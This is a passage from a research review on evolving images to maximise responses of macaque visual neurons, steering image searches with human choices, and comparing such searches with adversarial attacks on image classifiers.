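Charles Connor and colleagues pioneered the use of a genetic algorithm to search for the stimuli a neuron prefers. The neuron's firing rates determine which stimuli become parents of the next ones, so the researcher doesn't have to guess what the neuron responds to. Yamane, Carlson and colleagues (2008), in *A neural code for three-dimensional object shape in macaque inferotemporal cortex*, combined such a search with mathematical models of the responses. They concluded that macaque inferotemporal neurons explicitly encode the three-dimensional shape of objects, whereas earlier studies had concentrated on flat patterns.

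Yamane and colleagues used three-dimensional curvature and orientation to describe what the neurons respond to. This description is easy to interpret because the researcher knows the parameters of every stimulus. But a neuron may respond more strongly to an image that those parameters cannot produce. For example, a neuron that responds to faces might also respond to high curvature, even though curvature alone would not explain its response to faces. Ponce and colleagues therefore suggest checking the result with a less restricted search. If that search finds an image that excites the neuron more than the best shape does, the set of shapes was too narrow.

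### The XDream loop

Their own search, XDream, uses an image generator that Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs. The generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, which takes 196,608 numbers to specify. A genetic algorithm varies the codes.

Each search starts with 40 codes that produce blurry grey textures. The monkey gets drops of water or juice for keeping its eyes on a small spot on the screen. Each picture appears for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 100 to 200 milliseconds. The program measures the spike rate from 70 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appears and subtracts the baseline rate, measured during the first 60 milliseconds.

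The ten codes with the highest firing rates go into the next generation unchanged. The program makes another 30 by combining pairs of codes, more often choosing those with higher firing rates. Each new code takes three quarters of its numbers from one parent and a quarter from the other. Each of its 4,096 numbers then has a 25% chance of a random change.

A search ran for up to 250 generations over one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey was willing to keep looking at the spot. This allowed up to 10,000 presentations, close to the number of queries NES typically needed for a targeted attack on Inception-v3. At most 7,510 of the pictures were different, because ten in each generation after the first were repeats. Repeats reduce the effect of noise, since a picture that reached the top ten by luck has to draw a strong response again to stay there. The researchers also mixed in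 an equal number of presentations of fixed reference pictures to detect changes in the neuron or the recording.

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 searches in the IT cortex of six monkeys, using electrodes that picked up either one neuron or a small cluster. The firing rate for generated pictures rose significantly in 45 of the 46 searches, by an average of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the monkey.

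Exceeding the response to grey textures is a fairly easy test, so the researchers also compared the highest response to any generated picture with the highest response to any reference picture. The difference was significant in 25 searches, and the generated picture produced the higher response in 24 of them. In the other 21 searches, the difference was not significant. Noise inflates both maxima because each comes from single presentations, but the two sets had about the same number of presentations. The reference sets in the paper's examples contained either 108 or 2,550 pictures, and the larger sets were harder to beat.

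The exception was a site that responded most to photographs of an animal caretaker wearing the laboratory's protective mask and gown. Its response to these photographs was four spikes per second higher than its response to the best generated picture, a difference of 3.7% of the site's maximum rate. The generated pictures somewhat resembled the caretaker.

### What the images looked like

The generated pictures rarely looked like photographs. Searches using one neuron in PIT repeatedly produced a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller, rounded pink or brown region with several dark spots. Half of the ten natural images that this neuron responded to most showed the head and torso of a monkey. Another site produced a tan area with two large black dots side by side, and a site in a region that responds to places produced straight-edged shapes. Some results, such as a small black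 square, matched no obvious category. Searches for the same neuron on different days gave similar but not identical pictures.

People readily see faces in dots and blobs, so resemblance judged by eye is weak evidence. Ponce and colleagues tested whether a neuron's evolved picture could predict its responses to new images. They used the classifier AlexNet to find the natural images most similar to the evolved picture, along with others at medium and large distances from it, and showed them to the monkey in the same session. The evolved pictures drew the highest responses, followed by the most similar natural images. The response typically fell by 6 to 21 spikes per second with each step from near to medium to far, depending on the monkey. Responses would not have fallen this way if the researchers had only imagined the resemblance.

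They also ran six searches in V1, where researchers know roughly what to expect because many neurons respond to edges at a particular angle. The firing rate rose in all six searches. The angles in the evolved pictures matched the angles that the neurons favoured in a separate test, with an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data.

### Noise and the choice of search method

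Experiments on animals are too slow for comparing many versions of a search, so Xiao and Kreiman tested XDream on units in image classifiers. One unit in an AlexNet-type network had learned to detect goldfish. Its highest activation was 30.7 among 10,000 random ImageNet photographs and 40.6 among all 1.4 million. After 10,000 image presentations, XDream had produced an image with an activation of 72.4. XDream's images also activated most units more strongly than the best ImageNet photograph did in most of the layers they tested, including in a network trained on scenes instead of objects.

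Real neurons are noisier than these units. Suppose two pictures produce 20 and 18 spikes on average. Under the Poisson model, the weaker picture gets the higher count about a third of the time, so a search that shows each picture once will often rank such pairs wrongly. Showing each picture ten times would reduce the errors but leave time for only a tenth as many pictures.

Xiao and Kreiman added Poisson noise of this size to the units and compared the genetic algorithm with NES and a simple finite-difference method. All three methods searched the generator's codes. The table shows which method did best.

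| Layer | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet type, early | Genetic algorithm | Genetic algorithm |
| AlexNet type, middle | Genetic algorithm | Genetic algorithm |
| AlexNet type, late | Finite differences and NES | Genetic algorithm |
| AlexNet type, output | Finite differences and NES | Genetic algorithm and NES about equal |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, output | Finite differences and NES | Genetic algorithm and NES about equal |

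Noise hurt finite differences most, and that method often failed to find a good image. This fits the theory described earlier for searches with noisy values. A ranking of attack methods on classifiers may therefore not hold for neurons.

Noise also made the genetic algorithm less effective: it found pictures that beat the best of 1.4 million photographs in only two of the five layers, compared with nearly all layers without noise. But even when a good picture produced only five spikes on average, the algorithm's pictures beat the best photograph for around half of the units in every layer tested except the deepest.

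The Poisson model leaves out other sources of variation in neurons, such as adaptation, in which a neuron responds less to images that are shown repeatedly. In the search for the PIT neuron that led to the brown and pink pictures, the firing rate for generated pictures rose by about 52 spikes per second, while the rate for reference pictures fell by about 16. The change for reference pictures was significant in 15 of the 46 searches.

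A slow decline like this should do little harm to the search, because the program compares pictures only within a generation, and all of those are shown within a short time. But it makes progress look smaller than it is. Adaptation could be a bigger problem late in a search, when the generated pictures all look alike and the reference pictures are still varied, because the neuron might then adapt more to the generated ones.

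### How the search differs between areas

Later experiments replaced the genetic algorithm with CMA-ES. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity and gaze* (Rose, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) used it with the same kind of generator in 252 searches on two monkeys. In the table, the first percentage is the share of searches whose final pictures excited the site more than the first generation. The second is the share whose final pictures excited it more than the reference pictures, which the researchers chose because they already excited that site. The last column gives the median number of generations to reach half the maximum response.

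| Area | Monkey | Searches | Beat first generation | Beat reference pictures | Generations to half maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1/V2 border | A | 29 | 96.6% | 96.6% | 10.5 |
| V1/V2 border | B | 35 | 91.4% | 88.6% | 12.0 |
| V4 | A | 28 | 85.7% | 78.6% | 13.7 |
| V4 | B | 30 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 14.6 |
| IT | A | 70 | 71.4% | 61.4% | 17.5 |
| IT | B | 60 | 83.3% | 55.0% | 16.4 |

Searches took longer and failed more often in IT than in V1/V2. Rose and colleagues think this is because IT neurons respond to more specific features, which are harder to find. They saw the same slowdown in the later layers of AlexNet, where noise and adaptation do not affect responses. Searches in V1/V2 often produced colourless lines and edges, while those in IT produced forms that resembled faces, bodies or fruit.

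These differences could also come from the generator. If it draws textures more easily than whole objects, searching for the best image for a neuron that responds to objects will be slow or end with a poor picture. The generator can also add artifacts. Some pictures in the 2019 experiments contained the same odd patch to the right of centre. Ponce and colleagues identified it as a fault of the generator because it also appeared in simulated searches.

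### Two generators in parallel

Wang and Ponce tested the effect of the generator by running two searches at once for the same site. One used DeePSim, the generator from XDream. The other used BigGAN, which takes codes of 256 numbers and produces realistic pictures centred on an object. BigGAN's pictures had an FID of about 10 and DeePSim's about 197 (lower is more realistic). However, DeePSim is more flexible and can reproduce a random photograph much more faithfully than BigGAN, which tends to produce an object whatever the photograph shows.

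Both searches used CMA-ES, with the step size adjusted for each generator. The program showed pictures from the two searches in random order, so that any change in the monkey's attention or in the recording would affect both equally. After excluding short or unstable sessions, Wang and Ponce had 154 pairs of searches from two monkeys. They counted a search as successful if the firing rate in two consecutive generations was significantly higher than in the first two.

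| Area | Pairs of searches | Successful with DeePSim | Successful with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| V4 | 38 | 37 (97%) | 20 (53%) |
| PIT | 106 | 67 (63%) | 65 (61%) |

This measure puts BigGAN at a disadvantage, because its first pictures already excited the sites more than DeePSim's did and so had less room to improve. The final firing rates don't have this problem and show a similar pattern. In V1 and V4, DeePSim's final pictures produced higher rates than BigGAN's. In PIT, the two were almost identical when both searches succeeded (82.1% and 82.0% of the site's maximum), but BigGAN took about 18 generations to reach 80% of the maximum, compared with 22 for DeePSim.

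DeePSim's pictures also produced more spikes in PIT neurons than BigGAN's from 50 to 90 milliseconds after a picture appeared, while BigGAN's produced more from 110 milliseconds onwards. The result of a search therefore depends partly on the time window in which the researcher counts spikes. If the window had ended at 90 milliseconds, DeePSim's textures would presumably have scored higher than BigGAN's objects in PIT.

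The two searches usually produced pictures that looked quite different overall. For one site in PIT, DeePSim ended with a brown curved surface and BigGAN with a bird-like animal on grass. Both pictures excited the site about equally, and the animal's neck had a curved edge similar to the one in the DeePSim picture. Wang and Ponce argue that PIT neurons respond to such local features rather than to whole objects.

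To test this more generally, they used AlexNet's features to work out which part of the pictures best predicted the firing rate, and compared the results for the two generators. The typical correlation was 0.13 for the same site and close to zero for different sites. When they used another network to compare the final pictures, the similarity was 0.414 for the same site and 0.397 for different sites. Both differences are statistically significant but small, so shared features are probably only part of the explanation.

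The generators also differ in architecture, training method and code length, and Wang and Ponce acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from those of a preference for textures or objects. They argue that if DeePSim were simply easier to steer, it should have done better everywhere, including in PIT.

Researchers can reduce the number of dimensions they search. DeePSim's code has 4,096 numbers, but about 500 directions account for nearly all the variation in its pictures. For some searches, Wang and Ponce restricted CMA-ES to those directions. A full covariance matrix for 500 directions has 250,000 entries instead of 16.8 million, and the restricted searches needed fewer pictures to reach the same result.

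### Gradients through a fitted model

A researcher can also build a surrogate model of the neuron. This takes a set of images and the neuron's recorded responses to them, and usually a network that has already learned to classify pictures. In a simple version, the predicted firing rate is a weighted sum of the network's features:

$$\hat r(x) = b + \sum_j w_j\, \phi_j(x)$$

Here $\phi_j(x)$ is the activation of feature *j* for picture *x*, and the weights $w_j$ and the constant *b* are fitted to the recorded responses. Every part of the model has a derivative, so a program can use backpropagation to find the picture with the highest predicted rate. The researcher then shows that picture to the animal and compares the neuron's measured rate with the prediction. *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) and *Inception in visual cortex* (Walker and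 colleagues, 2018) both use this approach.

Xiao and Kreiman compare the choice between searching with a fitted model and searching directly on the neuron to the choice between surrogate and direct attacks on a classifier. Once the model is fitted, researchers can query it without further recordings, and its gradients make the search efficient. They can also use one set of recordings to model every neuron that the electrodes pick up, whereas a direct search normally follows one site at a time. But an image that strongly activates the model may not strongly activate the neuron.

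Transfer is a particular concern here because the search is for pictures unlike any in the fitting data. Suppose a model has a single feature that varies from 0 to 1 in ordinary photographs, and it predicts 10 + 20 × (feature) spikes per second. Gradient steps might produce a picture in which the feature is 3, so the model predicts a rate of 70. If the neuron's rate levels off at 35, the picture produces only half the predicted rate, though this is still higher than the 30 that the model predicts at most for photographs. The model could also be wrong about the direction, in which case the picture might do no better than a photograph.

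Ponce and colleagues report that their evolved pictures could excite neurons more than pictures optimised on network models of those neurons. A better model might close the gap, so this doesn't settle which approach is better in general. In Wang and Ponce's experiment with two generators, DeePSim produced higher activations than BigGAN in every network layer tested, even the output layer, which classifies objects, but PIT neurons responded equally to both. A model built from such a network's features might therefore underestimate how strongly a PIT neuron would respond to a realistic object.

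Researchers can also combine the two approaches, much as hybrid attacks do. A direct search produces hundreds or thousands of pictures with measured firing rates, many of them close to the best picture found, and researchers can fit a model to these data. Wang and Ponce fitted models to the data from each of their searches, then optimised new pictures on the models to bring out the features that mattered most. The models only predict the firing rates for these new pictures, and measuring the actual rates requires showing the pictures to the animal.

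This distinction would be especially important for people, whose brain activity researchers usually measure from outside the skull. XDream can use any response that a computer can quickly measure and turn into a number. Ponce and colleagues used the average response of up to 32 sites in each of three monkeys, and firing rates rose at 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the individual sites. They suggest that the method could also work with coarser signals, including functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. But blood flow takes several seconds to respond. At one picture every five seconds, 10,000 pictures would take about 14 hours, so a model fitted to existing recordings is an attractive alternative. Researchers would still need a new scan to test whether the brain responds as predicted to the picture that the model ranks highest.

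### Has the search found a peak?

A search can stop because it has reached a peak or because it can't find the way up. To tell these apart, Wang and Ponce took the final BigGAN code $z^*$ from a search and changed it in small steps along up to 20 directions at right angles to one another. For each direction *v*, they measured

$$r(\alpha) = f\left(G(z^* + \alpha v)\right)$$

where *G* is the generator, *f* the firing rate and α the distance moved. At a peak, the rate should fall on both sides, which gives a bell-shaped curve. On a slope, it should keep rising in one direction.

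After searches that had raised the firing rate strongly, 52% of the curves with a significant change were bell-shaped and 12% were slopes. After weaker searches, 25% were bell-shaped and 36% were slopes. Successful searches therefore often ended near a peak, at least along the directions tested. The peak may be only local, and the neuron could respond more strongly to another picture elsewhere in the generator's range or outside it.

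These results may also help explain a disagreement about neurons that respond to faces. Some researchers have reported that these neurons' firing rates keep rising as a face becomes more extreme in some respect, which gives a slope rather than a bell. Wang and Ponce suggest that the same neuron can show either shape, depending on how close the test images are to its peak.

Many different pictures may also excite a neuron about equally. Xiao and Kreiman ran pairs of searches for the same network unit from different starting points and got different pictures with similar activations. When they blended the codes of the two pictures, the halfway picture excited units in the later layers less than either original did, though still more than most photographs did. The pictures that excite a unit most may therefore form separate groups, or a curved set that a straight line between two codes passes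 outside of.

A full description of a neuron includes the changes to a picture that leave its response the same, as well as the picture it responds to most strongly. For example, a neuron that responds to a face wherever it appears does something different from one that responds to a face in only one position. Ponce and colleagues tested neurons' tolerance to such changes in two monkeys by moving, resizing and rotating three natural and three evolved pictures. When the pictures were ranked by the neurons' responses, these changes altered the ranking of the natural pictures less than that of the evolved ones. How tolerant a neuron appears may therefore depend on how strongly the test pictures excite it.

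Gradient-free search can look for such tolerance directly if the researcher changes what it maximises. Starting from a picture $x^*$, the program can score each candidate by

$$F(x) = D(x, x^*) - \lambda\, \left|f(x) - f(x^*)\right|$$

where *D* measures how different the two pictures are and λ sets the penalty for changing the response. The best candidates look as different as possible from the original but produce nearly the same firing rate. This reverses the aim of an adversarial attack. It also makes noise more of a problem, because the program has to detect that two firing rates are equal, and a single presentation of each picture says little about that.

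## How can people's judgements steer an image search?

Researchers can run the same kind of search with a person in place of the neuron. The program shows images, the person responds, and the program uses the response to make the next images. In most of these searches the person judges quality, for instance by picking the most attractive image. In an attack on a classifier, a person can instead judge how closely each altered image resembles the original. A search can also aim to change a person's behaviour, in which case the program measures that behaviour instead of collecting judgements.

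### Interactive evolution

Most genetic algorithms use a formula, called the objective function, to choose which candidates become parents. Interactive evolution replaces this function with a person's judgement. *Evolutionary Image Transition and Painting Using Random Walks* (2020) cites Hideyuki Takagi's 2001 review for this definition.

The artist William Latham and the mathematician Stephen Todd were among the pioneers in the 1980s. According to *Evolution & Foundation* (2026), selecting by hand in every generation was often tedious, so in 1989 they built a program, Mutator, that made the variations automatically and showed them on a screen. In 1991 Karl Sims evolved images from formulas such as sin(*xy*) + cos(noise(*x*)), where *x* and *y* give a pixel's position. A mutation might turn a "sin" into a "cos", and crossover might replace part of one formula with part of another. *Interactive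 Shape Perturbation* (2017) points out that users could make complex pictures without understanding the equations. *Recursivism* (2026) describes an installation Sims built with sixteen screens, where visitors chose the parents by standing on sensors in front of the pictures they liked.

The website Picbreeder made this a group activity. A user sees 15 images and picks one or more, and the site combines and mutates the small networks that draw them. Users can publish their results for others to develop further. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) reports that the site has over 10,000 published images and no overall goal. One of its creators, Kenneth Stanley, was evolving an image of an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*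 (2018) gives this as an example of finding something without looking for it.

Brian Woolley and Stanley later took images that users had found, including a skull and a butterfly, and made them the targets of an automated search. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that the search could not find the images again, although it used the same evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder. This is probably because an automated search keeps the candidates that most resemble the target, while the images that lead to a skull may look nothing like one. Picbreeder's users had no set target and published what they happened to find, so the result doesn't show that people are better at finding a given image.

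*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeats the experiment with vision-language models, which take pictures and text, in place of the users. Each model selects parents for up to 20 generations and publishes one image. Its instructions are to evolve images that resemble familiar objects, a more definite goal than Picbreeder's users had.

### Choosing instead of rating

A person who picks parents doesn't have to score them. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2025) gives several reasons to prefer choices to ratings. People find it hard to turn a preference into a number, they use rating scales differently, and what they have just seen strongly affects their scores. A choice can also provide several comparisons, since someone who picks one image out of five has preferred it to four others.

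Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compared six ways of giving feedback in a study of 360 people. Half gave feedback on summaries of news articles and half on the colours of photographs, for which a program adjusted brightness, contrast and three other settings. In both tasks, people who rated one result at a time went through significantly more rounds than people who chose between two. In the photograph task, rating one picture also took longer than choosing between two.

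People who rated several results side by side also needed fewer rounds than those who rated one at a time, so part of the advantage of choosing may come from seeing several images together. The rating and choice interfaces used different optimisation methods, although Ou and colleagues ran simulations to check that these performed about equally well.

A person choosing between images may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that pattern. People may also change their aim during a search. Most optimisation methods treat both as random errors around a fixed preference, which would be wrong for someone like Stanley, who began with a face and became interested in a car.

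### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

Interactive evolution normally uses a choice only to select the next parents. Preferential Bayesian optimisation fits a model to all the choices so far, which helps when a person can make only a few dozen. It assumes that each setting φ of the image has a hidden value *g*(φ) for the person, and that the person usually picks the higher value:

$$P(\varphi_1 \text{ over } \varphi_2) = \Phi\left(g(\varphi_1) - g(\varphi_2)\right)$$

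Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the difference into a probability. Two images of equal value each have a 50% chance. If one is better by 1, its chance is 84%, and if it is better by 2, its chance is 98%. When a person picks one of *m* images, Li and colleagues use a related formula:

$$P(\text{image } i) = \frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{g_j}}$$

With values of 1, 0 and 0, the best of three images has a 58% chance.

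Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants*, use the first formula. Their search repeats four steps:

1. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates *g* for every setting, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. It assumes that similar settings have similar values.
2. The program takes the setting with the highest estimate as the champion.
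3. As the challenger, it takes the setting for which it is least certain how a comparison with the champion would turn out. In symbols, the challenger maximises the variance of $\Phi(g(\varphi) - g(\varphi_{\text{champion}}))$.
4. The person picks one of the two, and the program updates the model.

Suppose the champion has a value of 1.0. Setting B has an estimated value of 0.9, give or take 0.1, and setting C has 0.5, give or take 1. The chance that the person prefers B to the champion is between about 42% and 50%, so asking about B would reveal little. The range for C is much wider, from about 7% to 69%, so C becomes the challenger even though its estimated value is lower.

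A retinal implant stimulates cells in the eye through electrodes, which makes the user see spots of light whose size and shape differ from person to person. The network that turns a picture into electrical signals therefore needs 13 numbers that describe the user. Schoinas and colleagues tested whether a search could find suitable numbers from choices alone. Their 17 participants were sighted students who looked at simulations of implant vision on a monitor, each with a different set of 13 numbers. In every trial they read a description such as "number eight" and picked the image that matched it better.

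After 60 choices, 16 of the 17 preferred the personalised images both to those from the same network with average settings and to those from a simple conversion of pixel brightness. All 17 did when the program's assumptions about the electrodes were wrong by up to 300%. When the 13 numbers came from outside the range used to train the network, 14 did, and the preference was much weaker. The average odds of choosing the personalised images over the simple conversion were then about 7 to 1, compared with about 800 to 1 in the main experiment.

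Earlier tests of the method had used a simulated person, who tended to choose the image with the smaller pixel error. The real participants made the same choice as the simulated one only about half the time, which is the rate expected by chance. Schoinas and colleagues conclude that people consider things that pixel error doesn't measure. Random variation in people's choices could also explain some of the disagreement, and showing the same pairs twice would help to separate the two explanations. The choices probably weren't all random, since the pixel error did fall during the search, though only to 0.27, compared with 0.07 in the simulations. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for blind users, whose vision also fades in ways that the still images did not reproduce.

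A program can finish in fewer rounds by using other people's preferences. Li and colleagues asked people to give photographs a certain mood, such as "warm". Participants needed 9.54 rounds on average when the program started with no data, 5.86 when it used models of earlier users who had aimed for the same mood, and 7.41 when it had data on other moods. The program gives more weight to earlier users whose models match the new person's choices, and less weight to all earlier users as it collects more of that person's choices. Like the priors in the bandit attack, these models help only if the new problem resembles the old ones.

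### Sampling with people

The image that best fits a category may reveal little about how a person understands it. Many different faces look serious, for example, and a search for the most serious one would miss most of them. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (Sanborn and Griffiths, 2007) introduced a way to sample the whole range.

Markov chain Monte Carlo is a method for drawing samples from a probability distribution π that is hard to calculate in full. The program starts with an image *x*, proposes a changed version *x\**, and moves to it with probability

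$$A = \frac{\pi(x^*)}{\pi(x) + \pi(x^*)}$$

Sanborn and Griffiths let a person make this decision. The participant sees both images and picks the one that belongs to the category. The chosen image becomes the starting point for the next step.

Suppose there are only two images, and a person considers the first three times as typical of a serious face as the second, so they pick the first 75% of the time. If the chain spends a share *s* of its time at the first image, the moves in both directions balance when 0.25*s* = 0.75(1 − *s*), so *s* is 0.75. The chain therefore visits the two images in the ratio 3 to 1, which matches how typical the person considers them.

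This works only if people sometimes pick the less typical image. If a person always picked the more typical one, the chain would only ever move to better images, so it would look for the best image instead of sampling the whole range. Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, explain the variation by assuming that people do aim for the better image but perceive its value with some noise. For a common type of noise, the probability of picking image 1 is

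$$P(1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(\ell_1 - \ell_2)}}$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the true values and γ is larger when there is less noise. If each value is the logarithm of how typical the image is, the chain visits images in proportion to typicality raised to the power γ. With γ = 2, the ratio of 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1, so the samples gather around the best images.

Searching by choosing between two images is slow, especially if each proposal changes the image only slightly. Harrison and colleagues therefore gave participants a slider that varies one property of the image, such as its hue. The participant moves it to the best position, and the next step varies another property. To compare the two methods, the researchers asked 422 people online to find colours for eight words, including "lavender" and "eggshell", and had 322 others rate the results. The slider produced better colours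 in fewer steps, and was still better after they accounted for the extra time each slider step takes.

Averaging ten people's slider positions at every step improved the colours further. But it took 12,000 responses instead of 1,200, with five chains of 30 steps for each word. Colour has only three dimensions, so for complex pictures Harrison and colleagues attached the sliders to the code of an image generator, as in the searches on neurons. They also warn that colour naming varies between cultures, so their results describe only the group they tested.

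*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) uses a similar procedure but replaces the participants with AI models that handle pictures and text. For "intelligent" faces, the eyeglasses slider stood out most from the others.

### People as the measure of similarity

Most attacks on classifiers use a norm to measure how much a picture has changed. Salamati and colleagues used people's judgements instead, but their attack still targets the classifier.

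In each generation, CMA-ES makes a set of altered pictures and the program queries the classifier with all of them. Any picture that still gets the right label appears on the screen as a black square. From the others, the person picks the ones closest to the original, with no time limit. CMA-ES treats these as its best candidates.

In the longest searches, the person picked 2 pictures out of 4 in each of 180 generations. A shorter version had 100 generations. Salamati and colleagues also ran searches in which the program darkened the red, green and blue in a picture by separate amounts. With only three numbers to find, these searches took three rounds, and the person picked 5 pictures out of 20 in each.

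The researchers applied the method to small photographs and traffic signs, and compared some of the results with those from searches using the L1 norm, the total size of the pixel changes. They thought the human-guided pictures looked better, but they based this on their own impression of a handful of examples. A stronger test would ask new people to pick the picture closer to the original, without telling them which method produced each one.

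If people disagreed about which pictures are similar, the result would depend on who did the picking. Salamati and colleagues therefore showed 20 people ten pictures, each with up to 20 altered versions, and asked them to pick the five closest versions. They measured disagreement by

$$\epsilon = \text{average of } \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |h_k - p_k|$$

where $h_k$ is 1 if a participant picked version *k* and 0 otherwise, and $p_k$ is the share of participants who picked it. The result was 0.73. Averaged over participants, the sum equals $\sum_k p_k(1 - p_k)$, which is roughly the number of one person's five picks that another person would leave out. Two people therefore typically agreed on more than four of their five picks.

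The five versions closest by L1 norm differed from people's picks by 1.18 on the same measure, so about 3.8 of the five matched a typical person's picks. People's picks matched one another more closely than they matched the norm's, but by less than half a pick.

The agreement is more impressive if people were choosing from many versions than from a few. The researchers had removed all the versions that the classifier still labelled correctly, and they don't report how many were left. If people picked 5 versions at random, they would differ by 3.75 picks on average with 20 versions on the screen, by 1.43 with seven, and by only 0.83 with six, which is close to the observed 0.73.

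### The test on a robustly trained network

Salamati and colleagues also attacked digit classifiers trained to keep the same label under any change within a given L-infinity budget. They compared CMA-ES with the Fast Gradient Sign Method.

| Budget used in training | Success of the gradient attack | Success of CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0% | 46.7% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 46.7% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 73.3% |
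| 0.15 | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| 0.20 | 36.7% | 83.3% |

The gradient attack had to stay within the training budget, while CMA-ES had no such limit. CMA-ES's pictures counted as adversarial examples if a person could still read the digit. Because the two columns use different criteria, the table doesn't show that CMA-ES is the stronger attack.

Other results in the paper suggest that the CMA-ES changes were far over budget. On ordinary digit classifiers, searches of the same length designed to keep the L-infinity norm small ended with average changes of 51% to 66% of the pixel range. An extra step to shrink the changes reduced this to between 14% and 37%. Even these smaller figures are well above most of the budgets in the table, and a robust network should need larger changes than an ordinary one.

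A fair comparison would hold both attacks to the same budget, or let the gradient attack also increase its changes until people could no longer read the digit. It would also use PGD instead of a single gradient step. The percentages are all consistent with a sample of only 30 pictures. These searches had 240 candidates and 120 parents per generation, and it is unclear whether a person picked 120 pictures at a time.

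The experiment does support the narrower claim that people can still read many digits after changes larger than the training budget, while the networks often can't. CMA-ES also succeeded more often on networks trained with larger budgets, although the attack didn't take the budget into account. Training for larger changes may have made these networks less accurate in other ways.

### How much a choice can reveal

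A choice among N possible answers carries at most log₂ N bits of information. There are 6 ways to pick 2 pictures out of 4, so that choice carries at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. There are 15,504 ways to pick 5 out of 20, so that choice carries at most about 13.9 bits.

| Task | Most bits per choice | Most bits per picture shown | Choices in one search | Most bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 (retinal implant) | 1 | 0.50 | 60 | 60 |
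| 2 of 4 (Salamati and colleagues) | 2.6 | 0.65 | 180 | 465 |
| 5 of 20 (Salamati and colleagues) | 13.9 | 0.70 | 3 | 42 |

Larger sets of pictures provide much more information per choice but only slightly more per picture. They save effort only if people can compare many pictures at a glance. In the study by Ou and colleagues, showing more options made each decision take longer.

People's choices usually carry less information than these limits allow. If a person picks the better of two images 75% of the time and makes random mistakes otherwise, a choice carries about 0.19 bits, less than a fifth of the maximum.

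A query in a label-only attack also yields at most one bit if it only checks whether the label is wrong, but the attack can use far more queries. Comparisons of HopSkipJump with other attacks used up to 20,000 queries per picture, which could provide 43 times as much information as the 180 choices. At five seconds each, 180 choices take 15 minutes, and 20,000 would take about 28 hours.

This limits what people can search for. On the small photographs, CMA-ES varied 1,024 numbers, so 465 bits come to less than half a bit per number, which is too little to decide whether each should go up or down. The search could still succeed because the program also queried the classifier up to 720 times, and because many different changes fool it. With only three colour settings to find, the 42 bits from three rounds come to 14 bits per setting.

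### Evolving images that disrupt memory

A search can also measure how an image affects a person who never judges it. *Human-in-the-loop synthesis of behaviorally salient "super-distractors"* (Sen, Parashar and colleagues, 2025) adapted the XDream method to evolve pictures that interfere with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. In each trial, the participant saw four pictures for a quarter of a second, one each above, below, left and right of the centre. After a brief burst of visual noise, they had to indicate where each picture had been.

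Three of the pictures came from a fixed set. The fourth was a ladybird made by the generator BigGAN, and the genetic algorithm gave it a higher score the more mistakes the participant made about the other three. Each participant had a separate search, which ran for four generations of ten ladybird pictures, with 400 trials in all. For eight of the 16 participants, accuracy was significantly lower in the last generation than in the first (*p* = 0.003).

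For the other eight, the researchers reversed the scores, so that the search favoured pictures that interfered least. Accuracy did not change significantly (*p* = 0.574), and Sen and colleagues conclude that tiredness did not cause the decline in the first group. But the reversed search, if it worked, should have raised accuracy in the second group. Tiredness could have cancelled that gain, and could then also have contributed to the decline in the first group. A third group, with parents chosen at random, would help to separate the two effects. The researchers also don't report whether the change in accuracy differed significantly between the groups, and a significant change in only one group does not establish that it did.

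The scores were also noisy. Each ladybird appeared in about ten trials per generation, which gave 30 answers about the other pictures. If a participant gets 80% of these answers right, chance alone changes the measured accuracy by about 7 percentage points, so the algorithm must often have selected the wrong parents. The final ladybirds looked more alike than the first, but the increase in similarity was not significantly larger than in the group with reversed scores (*p* = 0.195). It is therefore unclear whether the searches found particular features that disrupt memory.

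## Can small changes to an image mislead neurons and people as they mislead classifiers?

The usual definition of an adversarial example treats human judgment as correct, so under that definition no image can be adversarial for people. If a small change makes everyone see a dog in a photograph of a cat, they may be wrong, or the photograph may now show a dog. Researchers who try to mislead people therefore need another standard for the right answer.

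Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, treat the label that people gave the original picture as correct for the altered one, assuming that the change is too small to alter the true class. People with unlimited viewing time generally still give the original label, so someone who sees the picture for a fraction of a second can be wrong by their standard. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, show people two altered versions of the same picture, ask which looks more like a cat, for example, and test whether their choices lean the same way as a network's. This mostly avoids the need to call an answer right or wrong.

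Researchers can measure how much a small change to an image changes a neuron's firing rate, but they can't call the response wrong, because a neuron doesn't label images. They can also train a program to distinguish two categories using the responses of many neurons, then see how it classifies the responses to altered images.

### How researchers make the images

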